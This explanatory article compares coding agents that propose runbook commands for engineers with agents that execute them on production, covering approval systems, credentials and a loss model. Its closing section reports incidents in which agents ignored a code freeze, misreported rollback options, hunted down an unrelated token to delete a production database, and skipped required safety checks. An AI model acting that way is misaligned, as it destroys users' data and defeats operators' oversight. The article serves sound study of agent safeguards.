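# Coding agents and runbooks: proposing commands for a person to run versus direct access to production

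## What is a runbook, and what does a coding agent do with it?

A runbook is a written procedure for diagnosing or repairing a known kind of fault in a running computer service. Engineers also call it a playbook or a troubleshooting guide. It lists the checks to make, the commands to type, the results to expect and the step to take after each result. Until recently, a person typed the commands. Coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and run commands, can now follow runbooks too. A company that uses a coding agent has to decide whether the agent should run the commands itself or give them to an engineer to run.

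### Production, incidents and the engineer on call

Production is the set of live systems and data that real users depend on. Most companies also keep staging copies, where engineers test changes before releasing them to users. In *AI in SRE*, Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues point out that a failure in a development sandbox stays contained, while a wrong action in production can disrupt services widely and immediately.

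*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as an interval in which a service violates or credibly threatens an operational objective. The objective is usually a number, such as 99.9% of checkout requests succeeding. Incidents can happen at any hour, so the engineers who build a service take turns being on call. Whoever is on call acknowledges the alert, diagnoses the fault and mitigates it.

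Mitigating an incident can restore service without repairing the fault. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a payment service whose new release keeps objects in a cache that never stops growing. Memory runs short, payments slow down, the checkout page retries them, and the retries add more load. Restarting the program may bring response times down for a while and let customers pay again, but the faulty release is still there. Rolling back to the previous release removes the cause. An on-call engineer will often restart the program first and look for the cause afterwards.

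Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the discipline that developed around this work. Google started it more than two decades ago. SRE's main ideas are to set explicit reliability targets, to work within an "error budget" (the amount of failure that a target permits), and to steadily replace repetitive manual work with software.

### What a coding agent is

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop. The model produces a command for the shell or a cloud provider's API, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the output as text. The model then produces the next command based on everything so far. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit.

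This loop handles diagnostic commands, which only read the state of a system, and state-changing commands the same way, as strings of text. The credentials in the agent's environment, meaning the keys, tokens and roles that let their holder act on a system, determine what a command can do when it runs. If an engineer starts an agent in her own terminal, it can often access whatever she can. At Google, Papapanagiotou and colleagues rule out this kind of access for production because one errant prompt could bring down serving infrastructure worldwide.

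The same model can do quite different jobs. Zhao and colleagues use "copilot" only for a system that retrieves or writes advice while a human judges it and carries it out. They call a system an "operational agent" if it pursues a goal by repeatedly making observations and using tools.

### A full disk, step by step

Suppose an online shop keeps its orders in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, and at three in the morning an alert reports that the database's disk is 95% full. The runbook for this alert has five steps:

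1. Measure disk use.
2. Find what is growing.
3. Check whether a disconnected replica is holding back old write-ahead log files.
4. Remove the cause.
5. Verify.

Step 3 needs some explanation. PostgreSQL records changes in a write-ahead log (WAL) before it alters the data files. If the server crashes while writing a page of data, it can restore that page from the log, according to the PostgreSQL manual. A replica, another server that holds a copy of the database, also uses the log to stay current, reading it from the main server, the primary. The primary can keep a replication slot for a replica so that it misses nothing if it falls behind. The slot marks the replica's place in the log, and the primary keeps every log file from that point on. If the replica dies and nobody removes its slot, the mark stops moving and the files pile up. The setting `max_slot_wal_keep_size` can limit how much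 log is kept for a slot, but its default is −1, which means no limit.

In the orders database example, `df -h` confirms that the disk is 95% full. Running `du -sh` on one directory after another shows that most of the space is in `pg_wal`, which holds the log files. Then `select * from pg_replication_slots` lists the slots. PostgreSQL's *pg_replication_slots* explains that `active` is true only while something is streaming from the slot, `restart_lsn` marks the oldest piece of log that the replica might still need, and `inactive_since` gives the time streaming stopped. One slot, `orders_replica_2`, has been inactive for nine days and is hundreds of gigabytes behind. All the commands so far are diagnostic.

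If the replica is dead, the right repair is one line, `select pg_drop_replication_slot('orders_replica_2');`. But an `active` value of false could mean that the server was scrapped, is rebooting or has lost its network link, so a person has to find out what happened to the machine. Without the slot, the primary may delete log files that a returning replica needs, and someone may then have to rebuild the replica from scratch. The software company GitLab publishes a runbook for this fault, *PostgreSQL*, which puts such a rebuild at several hours. The runbook also allows dropping the slot of a replica that could still be saved, if other healthy replicas exist and a person judges that getting the primary back sooner matters more, which can't be determined from the database.

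Deleting the oldest files in `pg_wal` by hand is a plausible but wrong repair. The directory is full of logs, and deleting old logs is a common way to free space on a full disk. Before version 10 the directory was called `pg_xlog`, and according to PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2017), users had mistaken it for inessential logs and removed files, "causing irrecoverable data loss". The developers renamed it to discourage the mistake. GitLab's engineers keep manual deletion as a last resort, which they call "extremely hazardous". Their procedure is to run `pg_controldata` to find the file from which crash recovery would start, delete only files older than that one, keep any file ending in `.history`, and remove as few of the oldest files as possible.

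Doing nothing would be safer than deleting the wrong file. If the disk that holds the log fills up, the server may panic and shut down, according to PostgreSQL's *Disk Full Failure*. For a shop, that outage would be expensive. But GitLab's engineers expect the server to restart and recover normally once it has space, whereas a server that has lost a log file it needed may not recover at all.

Step 5 does not catch the error either, at least if "verify" means checking disk use again. PostgreSQL removes old log files only at its periodic checkpoints, so the disk can stay at 95% for minutes after the correct repair. The wrong repair lowers disk use immediately, so it looks better if disk use is the only check.

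### Where the written steps run out

Five short steps, then, and the person or program following them has to supply a good deal that is not in the text.

Part of the agent's work is correcting steps that have gone stale. The opening checks in GitLab's runbook still measure `pg_xlog`, a directory that PostgreSQL renamed in 2017; the new name appears only further down. The same release renamed a repair tool, as PostgreSQL's *pg_resetxlog renamed to pg_resetwal* records, so any older guide that relies on the tool now contains a command that no longer works. These failures are at least easy to notice, because the shell reports that no such file exists and the reader knows to check the step again.

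A runbook can also go out of date less noticeably, when a command still works but now does something more. The PostgreSQL 19 documentation has a caution about logical slots, which send a stream of row changes to another system instead of maintaining an exact copy. On a server with `wal_level` set to `replica`, dropping the last logical slot also turns off logical decoding, the feature that produces the stream, and this invalidates slots on standby servers. The slot in the orders example is probably physical, so this wouldn't affect it. But a runbook written for an older version that uses one command for both kinds of slot would run without error and have effects its author never considered.

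A runbook can also leave out context that its author took for granted. GitLab's servers hold a file named `DO_NOT_MOVE_THIS_FILE`, which takes up space that an engineer can release in an emergency, and the runbook's instruction for a crashed server is to delete it. That instruction is meaningless on anyone else's server, and even at GitLab the file's name suggests the opposite. PowerSync, a company whose product copies data out of PostgreSQL, publishes a maintenance command that drops every inactive slot. The command is reasonable on a database where every inactive slot is a leftover, but on the orders database it would also remove the slot of any healthy replica that happened to be restarting.

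The next step in a runbook depends on what its reader observes. If table data is filling the disk and not the log, dropping a slot does not help. If the server has already crashed, someone must free enough space to start the server before they can drop the slot. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer case from Microsoft, a guide for drops in a service's availability. The engineer finds the most common error in the logs and stops if it is a known one. Otherwise, she looks for a recent deployment, and if it changed the file where the error arises, the guide recommends a rollback. If not, she compares the service's availability over time with that of a service it depends on. If the correlation is strong, the ticket goes to the other team, and if it is weak, the ticket goes to an engineer for further investigation. Only the rollback changes production, and reaching any of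 the four endings does not mean that the fault is gone.

### How good the guides are

The most detailed figures on the quality of runbooks come from Microsoft. *AutoTSG* (Shetty, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company had more than 50,000 troubleshooting guides, which over 60,000 engineers used every month. The guides seem to help. Among incidents serious enough to page someone, those in which an engineer opened a guide took about 13 hours on average to mitigate, compared with about 19 hours for the rest. But the comparison is observational, and faults common enough to have a guide may well be easier to fix.

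The same researchers sorted 428 comments that engineers left on 394 guides over four months. Of these, 367 came with a thumbs-down. Missing information accounted for 32% of the comments, broken links for 13%, incorrect content for 11%, empty pages for 7% and outdated pages for 6.5%. These are shares of comments, mostly from dissatisfied engineers, so they don't show what share of Microsoft's guides have each problem. Walia (2026), in *FixItFlow*, gives the same top three percentages to two decimal places, so they almost certainly come from the same data.

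Mao and colleagues went through the text itself. Pairs of reviewers, an engineer with a researcher where possible, labelled 92 guides from nine teams line by line. Most guides had 5 to 15 steps. Many of those steps called for a database query, and the queries averaged 27 lines, with the longest at 109. The problems that the reviewers found fell out like this:

| Kind of problem | Share of all problems | Typical case |
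|---|---|---|
| Clarity and precision | 37.4% | An action without a description, or a condition without a number |
| Database instructions | 27.2% | A query with a fixed value in it, such as a time range |
| Data flow | 20.4% | No indication of where an input comes from |
| Presentation | 9.9% | Poor formatting |
| Control flow | 5.1% | No way to infer the next step |

The fixed time range causes no error, so it is easy to miss. A query pasted in from last spring's incident returns last spring's logs, formatted as usual. Mao and colleagues concluded that most of the guides were not fit for automation as they stood. They had picked guides that teams used often, and rarely used ones could easily be worse. Neither team ran the commands to get its count, so both counts would leave out stale steps that nobody had run into yet.

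### A fixed script and an agent that rereads the text

Automating a runbook used to mean turning it into a script. For the full disk, an engineer might write one that drops any replication slot inactive for more than seven days. The script applies the same rule on every run, so colleagues can review it once and test it on a staging copy. But it can't handle a situation its author did not foresee, such as a replica that is down for a ten-day hardware repair.

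*Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that automated pipelines at Microsoft already resolve the most frequent and easiest incidents, but that complex ones still need an engineer. Zhao and colleagues attribute this limit to the systems themselves, whose parts and connections change too fast for fixed rules to cover many investigations. Papapanagiotou and colleagues make a similar point about Google, though in a paper presenting the agents that Google built to fill the gap.

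An agent starts from the prose every time and works out commands for the server it is working on. A script would stop at the missing `pg_xlog` directory, but an agent can list the parent directory, find `pg_wal` and continue. This is a real advantage when guides are in the condition that the Microsoft studies describe.

But the agent can also change steps that were correct. When Mao and colleagues had models compose queries from the templates in a guide, the models sometimes ignored the template and wrote their own query, which the researchers call "instruction drift". Other queries lost a condition or a whole sub-query, or had faulty escape characters. A diagnostic query that loses a condition returns the wrong rows, but a command for dropping inactive slots that loses the condition naming `orders_replica_2` drops every inactive slot.

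StepFly addresses this by making part of the process a script again. Before any incident, a model turns each query in the guide into a small program with blanks for the parameters, and turns the guide's steps into a graph of permitted transitions, which the guide's author reviews. During an incident, the agent works on one step at a time, filling in the blanks without rewording the query and then interpreting the result. Shetty and colleagues had earlier aimed for something closer to a pure script, converting guides into executable notebooks that engineers could test and maintain like other code.

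Engineers can also check a script months before it runs, whereas an agent derives its commands from the runbook during the incident. Anyone who wants to check those commands has to do it then, even if it is three in the morning and the disk is 95% full.

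## What changes when a person, not the agent, runs the command?

Checking a command and running it are separate jobs, and a company can divide them between an engineer and an agent in three ways.

In a propose-only arrangement, the agent writes the command and a person runs it. The agent has no credentials that could change production. In the full-disk case, the agent would print the command that drops `orders_replica_2`, and the engineer would paste it into her own database session, where it would run with her permissions.

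In approve-then-execute, the agent holds the credential. It shows a person each state-changing command and runs it if the person agrees. In unattended execution, the agent runs the command without asking anyone.

Under approve-then-execute, the agent runs the command, but the arrangement is easy to confuse with propose-only because in both the engineer reads a command and decides whether it should run. Azure SRE Agent, which handles incidents on Microsoft's cloud, can work by approve-then-execute. In a typical case from *Run Modes*, part of its documentation, the agent reports that a web app is short of memory, proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and offers two buttons, Approve and Deny. If the engineer clicks Approve, the agent runs the restart. Amazon's competing product, AWS DevOps Agent, works the same way. According to AWS's *ApprovalAction*, the agent's execution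 pauses for the person's decision and resumes once the service receives it.

If the approval pause fails or doesn't cover some action, approve-then-execute becomes unattended execution. A propose-only arrangement doesn't depend on a pause, because a bad command remains text until somebody runs it.

AWS DevOps Agent went from only proposing changes to also making them, with a person's approval, on 25 August 2026, according to Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. Before that, AWS had advised customers who wrote their own access policies for the agent to grant only read permissions. Takayama tested the new ability by breaking a demonstration system in two ways. The first fault was a missing firewall rule in front of a database. The agent diagnosed it and wrote a repair plan, but could not carry out the plan because adding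 such a rule was not on AWS's list of supported actions. The second fault was a missing network route. The agent asked for approval, Takayama gave it, and the agent added the route, after which the application recovered. With the same settings, the product was in effect propose-only for the first repair and approve-then-execute for the second.

### Google's five levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Google's arrangements as five levels of autonomy, based on who approves a change and who carries it out ("actuates" it). Zhao and colleagues also number their levels L0 to L4 but define them differently, so the table gives the nearest match.

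| Google's level | Who approves | Who carries out the change | Arrangement | Nearest level in Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | No agent | None |
| L1, assisted | Person | Person | Propose-only | L1, copilot, or L2, read-only investigator |
| L2, partial autonomy | Person | Agent | Approve-then-execute | L3, supervised operator |
| L3, high autonomy | Agent, for well-defined scenarios | Agent | Unattended execution of bounded actions | L4, bounded closed loop |
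| L4, full autonomy | Agent | Agent | Unattended execution of a whole incident | None |

So an "L2 agent" at Google changes production, while one in the survey can only read from it. Google's summary table is also a little confusing, because it has a column headed "Mitigate" where the written definitions have approval, and it shows monitoring as automated at L0, where the definitions have people doing everything.

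At L4, the agent plans a sequence of actions, watches their effects, and tries something else or rolls back if the actions don't help. At L3, it can take only particular actions in particular situations, and people handle new situations.

Google assigns levels to actions as well as to agents. AI Operator, its agent for responding to production alerts, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, an action is at L2 either because a safety check has failed or because engineers are still learning to trust the safeguards. They expect that learning phase to be short, so Google sees routine human approval as temporary.

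L1 corresponds to propose-only, except that Google's definition requires a person to carry out the change without limiting what the agent is able to do. An agent that only gives advice but runs in a terminal with full production rights would meet the definition of L1 without being propose-only.

Few of the systems in the research literature can make changes. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and classified each by what it did when its developers evaluated it. Fourteen were copilots, six were read-only investigators, and two had write authority. Neither of those two had been tested in a controlled comparison of outcomes in production, so we can't tell from this literature whether approve-then-execute works better than propose-only.

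### Whether the agent must ask, and what it can reach

Microsoft's documentation distinguishes between two settings that people often lump together as "autonomy". The run mode determines whether the agent must ask before acting, and the permission level determines which resources the agent's own account can read or change. A change to Azure infrastructure has to satisfy both.

Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes two permission levels, Reader and Privileged, and an agent's run mode is either Review or Autonomous. A Privileged agent is approve-then-execute in Review mode and unattended in Autonomous mode. A Reader agent is not quite propose-only.

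When a Reader agent tries to make a change, Azure blocks it. The agent then shows the failed command to an administrator and asks to run it again with the administrator's credentials, which Microsoft calls acting "on behalf of" the user. The button reads "Grant permissions" instead of "Approve action". If the administrator clicks it, the agent makes the change. This is approve-then-execute, and the administrator's credentials may allow more than the agent's own. It also happens in Autonomous mode, so an agent that doesn't need approval to act may still have to ask because it lacks the permissions.

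One click can cover more than one command. In what Microsoft calls a deep investigation, the agent reuses the administrator's token for every operation in the task. *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, another version of the same Microsoft guide, mentions only the simpler case, in which the agent returns to its own account after the operation. An administrator who read only that version might not expect a later command in the same task to run with her rights.

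Reader agents also have a small write permission of their own. At either level, Microsoft gives the agent a role that can close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription, the billing unit that contains a customer's resources. Closing an alert doesn't alter the shop's database, but it could leave a fault there unnoticed. Microsoft's *Manage Agent Permissions and Resources* describes the Reader level as "Read-only. Actions require your approval." This description leaves out the borrowed credentials, which explain how a read-only agent can take actions at all.

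A new agent starts in Review mode, but its incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, so an engineer who writes a response plan for production has to change the default to follow that recommendation.

OpenAI makes the same separation for its coding agent, Codex. *Agent approvals & security* describes a "sandbox mode", which limits what Codex can technically do, and an "approval policy", which determines when it must ask before acting. If the policy is never to ask, Codex in a read-only sandbox can only look at files, while Codex with full access can do anything the engineer's machine allows. The approval policy therefore means little to an engineer unless she also knows the sandbox mode.

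By default, Codex on an engineer's own machine can edit the project she is working on but has no network access. A command to a production server needs the network, so Codex has to ask her for permission. If she agrees, Codex runs the command from her machine, often with whatever credentials it finds there. This is approve-then-execute by the definitions above, though many engineers would describe it as using an assistant to help them type.

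### What the person adds

Most obviously, a person adds a second judgement. She can notice that a command names the wrong server or is missing a condition. This helps only if she makes different mistakes from the agent. If she reads only the agent's summary, and that summary is based on a misread log, she will probably agree with it.

She may also know things that are not in any log, for instance because a colleague has told her that `orders_replica_2` is coming back from repair this afternoon. An approval button makes use of such knowledge only if the person who can press it has that knowledge. In Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, the engineers who diagnose faults are "standard users", who can ask the agent for a fix but cannot approve it. Only administrators can approve fixes, and Microsoft suggests giving that role to managers, cloud administrators and incident commanders. In a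 large company, the administrator on duty may never have heard of the replica.

When the agent can only propose commands, there is a pause before each one runs. During that pause, another alert can arrive, a colleague can object or the missing server can reappear. The engineer also sees the result of one command before she runs the next. AWS also requires approval for each change. A borrowed token that lasts for a whole deep investigation removes some of these pauses.

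When a person runs a command, production logs show her account, so colleagues know whom to ask about it afterwards. With approve-then-execute, a person approves the command and the agent runs it. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists the approval and the execution as separate types of log entry, which an investigator has to match up. The combined record may well be fuller than an engineer's shell history, since it also includes the agent's tool calls and their results, but the approval it documents may come from someone who couldn't have written the command herself.

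When an agent and a person share credentials, the logs can't reliably show which of them ran a command. Polyclaw's *Agent Identity*, the documentation of a small open-source agent, explains that early versions used the owner's Azure session, so every call carried the owner's credentials and the agent could delete whatever the owner could. A log of such a deletion would presumably name the owner, even though the agent ran the command. Google requires agents to have identities that machines can tell apart from human ones, partly so that engineers can trace each action to the agent that took it.

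An approval button can at least partly provide a second judgement, local knowledge, a pause and a person who is in some sense the command's author. But only the propose-only arrangement, where a person runs the command, removes the direct route from the agent's mistake to the live system.

An approval system has to recognise which actions need approval. Microsoft's Review mode stops the agent before operations on Azure infrastructure, but not before it sends an email, posts to a chat channel or queries an outside data source, though administrators can add rules for those. Codex always asks before making a call that a connected tool labels as destructive, so that safeguard depends on the label being correct. When the agent has no credential, nobody has to list every dangerous action in advance.

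OpenAI lets users send eligible approval requests to a second agent instead of a person. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of its internal use, 720 of the coding agent's 10,000 actions went to this reviewer, which refused 7. These were software development tasks, not repairs to production, and the refusal rate of about 1% could mean that the proposals were good or that the reviewer was lenient. An "approved" log entry therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a person approved the action.

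With code review, a person can approve a production change without having to paste or run a command. In an AWS walkthrough, a coding agent called Kiro writes a fix for an incident and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the team's code. A developer reviews and merges it, and a deployment pipeline, which holds the production credential, then makes the change. If the agent can't merge its own pull request or reach production another way, this setup has the main safety property of propose-only.

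### The engineer's own reach

A command, such as one that drops every inactive replication slot, does the same damage whether a person or the agent runs it. An engineer's credentials also often give broader access than the agent's. Microsoft's borrowed credentials exist because administrators can do things that the agent can't.

AWS's ready-made policy for the agent's role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows almost every operation on every resource in the account, apart from services that manage identities, accounts and credentials. AWS treats these permissions as a maximum. After each approval, it issues a temporary credential that works only for the approved operation and resource, as Takayama explains, and it builds that credential only from its list of supported actions. An engineer who pastes the same command runs it with all of her role's permissions. If she pastes it into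 a window connected to the wrong account, only her role's limits protect that account.

The agent also refuses to delete resources, even if the policy allows it and a person has approved it. AWS says the operator should delete them with her own credentials. This keeps the agent from deleting something by mistake, but people then run some of the most dangerous commands under some of the broadest roles, possibly by copying text that the agent wrote.

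Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that failures can spread further and faster with agents than with human operators, because of the speed and scale at which agents work. This can happen even when the agent's credential is narrower than the engineer's. An engineer who types one command at a time may notice after the second that something is wrong, and by then an agent could have sent fifty. A company can reduce the damage from a single command by narrowing the credential, and the damage from a run of commands by slowing the agent down. Having a person run the commands slows the agent down but doesn't narrow the credential.

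### A simple model of the loss

A rough formula helps separate the effect of checking from the effect of withholding the credential. The numbers here are made up for illustration.

Expected loss = N·p·(1 − c)·L + M·q·L′

The first term covers the runbook. N is the number of state-changing steps the agent plans over some period, p is the share it proposes wrongly, c is the share of those errors a person catches, and L is the average loss when a wrong step runs. The second term covers harmful actions that no runbook called for, such as when an agent looking for a shortcut comes across a credential and deletes something. M is the number of sessions in which the agent can reach a working credential, q is the average number of such actions per session, and L′ is the average loss from each.

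Suppose the agent proposes 200 steps and 5% of them, or ten, are wrong. If the person catches 60% of the wrong steps, four run. If she catches only 10%, because she is tired or has got used to clicking Approve, nine run.

| Arrangement | Wrong steps that run, c = 0.6 | Wrong steps that run, c = 0.1 | Harmful actions outside the runbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose-only, no credential in reach | 4 | 9 | 0 |
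| Approve-then-execute | 4 | 9 | M·q |
| Unattended execution | 10 | 10 | M·q |

The first term is the same for propose-only and approve-then-execute. Typing a command might make people read it more carefully than clicking a button does, which would change c, but that needs evidence. When checking is poor, both are also close to unattended execution in this term, because nine of the ten wrong steps still run. The second term is the one that propose-only reliably changes.

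How much that is worth depends on L′. The fall in checking from 60% to 10% adds 5L to the expected loss, because five more wrong steps run. Suppose the agent works through 200 sessions and takes a harmful action outside the runbook in one session per thousand, so that M·q is 0.2. The second term then equals 5L if L′ is 25L. If a typical wrong step causes a ten-minute outage, 25L is an outage of a little over four hours, and losing a database could easily be worse. But someone who thinks the approval system stops nearly every such action would put q close to zero and see little difference between propose-only and approve-then-execute.

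Propose-only removes the second term only if the agent cannot reach any working credential. Telling the agent in its prompt to suggest commands without running them isn't enough if it is in a terminal where the engineer has already logged in to production. In Codex's cloud version, a setup phase can use the customer's stored secrets, but the system removes them before the agent starts work. Microsoft's *security overview* describes a weaker protection, in which a proxy attaches tokens to outgoing requests so that the agent's tool code never handles them. This makes a token harder to leak, but the agent's requests still arrive with the token's authority, so M·q does not go to zero.

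The model leaves out the mistakes a person can make while running the commands, such as pasting half a line or choosing the wrong window. If one command in a hundred goes wrong this way, 200 steps add two errors to the four that a good check misses. An agent that runs exactly the text the person approved avoids the two added errors. In the model, every mistake is also equally easy to catch, although the most damaging ones may be the hardest to see.

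The calculation also leaves out delay. On average, checking a step saves p·c·L, the chance that the step is wrong times the share of errors the check catches times the loss from a wrong step. If 5% of steps are wrong and each wrong step causes ten hours of outage, a check that catches 60% of errors saves 18 minutes per step, and one that catches 10% saves three. If customers can't pay while the command waits, and an engineer takes ten minutes to wake up and open her laptop, only the check that catches 60% is worth the delay.

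## What has gone wrong when agents could act directly on live systems?

An agent with a working credential can do harm by carrying out a wrong repair step or by doing something nobody asked for. Five published incidents include examples of both. In each, an agent ran the command itself, unlike the incidents at Meta and in Amazon's retail business, where a person acted on an agent's advice.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

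Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out Replit, a platform where an agent writes programs from users' descriptions in ordinary language. The agent was working in development but could also reach the live database.

Lemkin's project was under a "code and action freeze", so the agent was supposed to change nothing in production. The agent ran commands anyway and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune reported on 23 July 2025. Evidently no software enforced the freeze, and nothing separated development from production data.

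The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking their code.

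When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model produces explanations of its own behaviour the same way it produces any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged what the agent told him about the database.

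### Kiro and Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a production system. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had left the agent to resolve an issue without intervening. AWS told The Stack that an engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected", so Kiro presumably had those permissions too.

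On 19 February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing four sources, that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed (as recounted by GeekWire). The affected service, in one region in mainland China, was Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending.

Two checks seem to have been missing. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access afterwards, so it presumably had no such rule for this role before. AWS also says that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, so somebody must have switched the prompts off or approved the actions. Amazon has not said which happened or how the engineers restored the service.

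Amazon replied on 20 February that the cause was user error, "not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. But the role's excessive permissions and the agent's choice to delete the environment can both be causes. The permissions explain why Kiro could delete it, and Amazon has offered no other account of why it did. An engineer with the same role could have typed the same command, though most engineers would probably have tried something smaller first.

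Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* links a second outage to another Amazon assistant, Q Developer. Amazon's post called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. The denial therefore leaves open whether an AI tool caused the outage.

### Claude Code and DataTalks.Club, February 2026

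Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. In early March, he published *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* under the name alexeyondata. It is the most detailed of the five accounts, and in it he blames himself.

On the evening of 26 February, he set out to move a different website to AWS. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it has created. `terraform plan` does a dry run, `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes every resource listed in the state file.

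Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform. He put both in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, so the agent's access covered both. The deletion then came about in several steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of any existing resources and began creating duplicates.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the command and told Claude to delete only the duplicates.
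3. While Claude was doing that, he copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed Claude to it for comparison.
4. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. Claude reported that it could not finish the job one resource at a time and would run `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler".

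Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let the command run. He could have stopped it, but he judged it by the agent's description. A dry run at that point would have listed the production database among the things to be deleted.

The command removed the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers, along with the automated snapshots. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and one table had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev paid for a higher tier of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and the support staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own console. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

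He has since set up backups outside Terraform's control, a nightly test that restores one of them, deletion protection and a shared location for the state file. Agents now propose Terraform commands instead of executing them, and he reviews each plan and runs every destructive action himself.

### Cursor and PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells reservation software to car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in the company's staging environment when the agent ran into a credential that didn't match. The founder, Crane, describes what followed in the post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

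Nobody had given the agent a production credential for this task, but it searched for one and found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove domain names, but it worked for his entire account at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. The agent used it to send one request, `volumeDelete`, which deleted the storage volume holding the production database. Deletions made in Railway's dashboard took effect after 48 hours and could be undone until then, but those sent straight to the API took effect immediately.

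The backups disappeared too. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

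The deleted data could be recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message from Crane, dated 27 April, saying that Railway has recovered the data. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer is back "with all their data". Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Tom's Hardware calls the recovery "apparently" full. That caution seems right, because neither company has published a count of what came back or explained how PocketOS merged it with the bookings made in the meantime.

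Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. It also says it will make the scope of each token clearer.

### Who was at fault at PocketOS

Crane blames the vendors. He argues that the guardrails Cursor advertised against destructive actions did not work. He also says Railway ran an irreversible deletion without asking for confirmation, stored each volume's backups in that same volume, and issued tokens that nobody could restrict.

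Railway disputes only part of this. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed. The narrower tokens might not have helped. Apart from permissions for third-party apps, Railway lists no token types limited to particular operations, so a token for managing domain names in the production environment could probably still have deleted the production database.

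Crane's critics point to his own choices. He left a live token in a file the agent could read, and he assumed the token could do only what he had created it for, although nothing in the form indicated this. His post quotes the warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software disasters, calls the poorly supervised agent only one factor in the failure. The Freedom of the Press Foundation uses the case to recommend giving agents extremely limited permissions and keeping redundant backups.

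Railway should also have seen the danger. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer wrote on Railway's forum that he had deleted the wrong volume and lost his production data. A Railway employee replied, in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Yet Crane says that when he reported his own loss, Railway's chief executive answered that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

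### Azure SRE Agent and a virtual machine

Microsoft describes a failure of its Azure SRE Agent in an article about what it learned from running the agent in production for a year. The agent's task was to deallocate virtual machines, which means shutting them down and releasing the hardware they run on. It was authorized to do this, and its instructions required five safety checks first.

During one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third of five checks. The agent compared the situation with a remembered case in which deallocation had been safe, and deallocated the machine without the last two checks. Nothing outside the agent required all five to pass, and the approval policy didn't cover the path the agent used.

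Microsoft does not say when this happened, whose machine it was, what damage followed or how anyone recovered. The damage may have been slight, since an engineer can normally restart a deallocated machine. Microsoft now says that in production the agent may read freely, must wait for approval before any change and cannot delete anything. The company considers these limits too blunt because they treat every change alike, and it is building a guard to assess each action separately. The product documentation describes an Autonomous mode, so the limits may apply only to Microsoft's own systems.

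### Repairs and improvisations

The agents were doing quite different kinds of work when things went wrong.

| Case | What the agent was doing | Had anyone asked for a deletion or shutdown? | Reach of the credential | Where the recovery came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Building an application | No, changes were frozen | Development and production | Rollback |
| Kiro | Resolving an issue | Not as far as anyone has reported | Broader than expected | Not reported |
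| DataTalks.Club | Cleaning up after a failed migration step | Yes, but only of the duplicates | Both projects | A snapshot that AWS held |
| PocketOS | A routine task in staging | No | The whole hosting account | Disaster copies that Railway held |
| Azure SRE Agent | Following a shutdown procedure | Yes, after five checks | As intended | Not reported |

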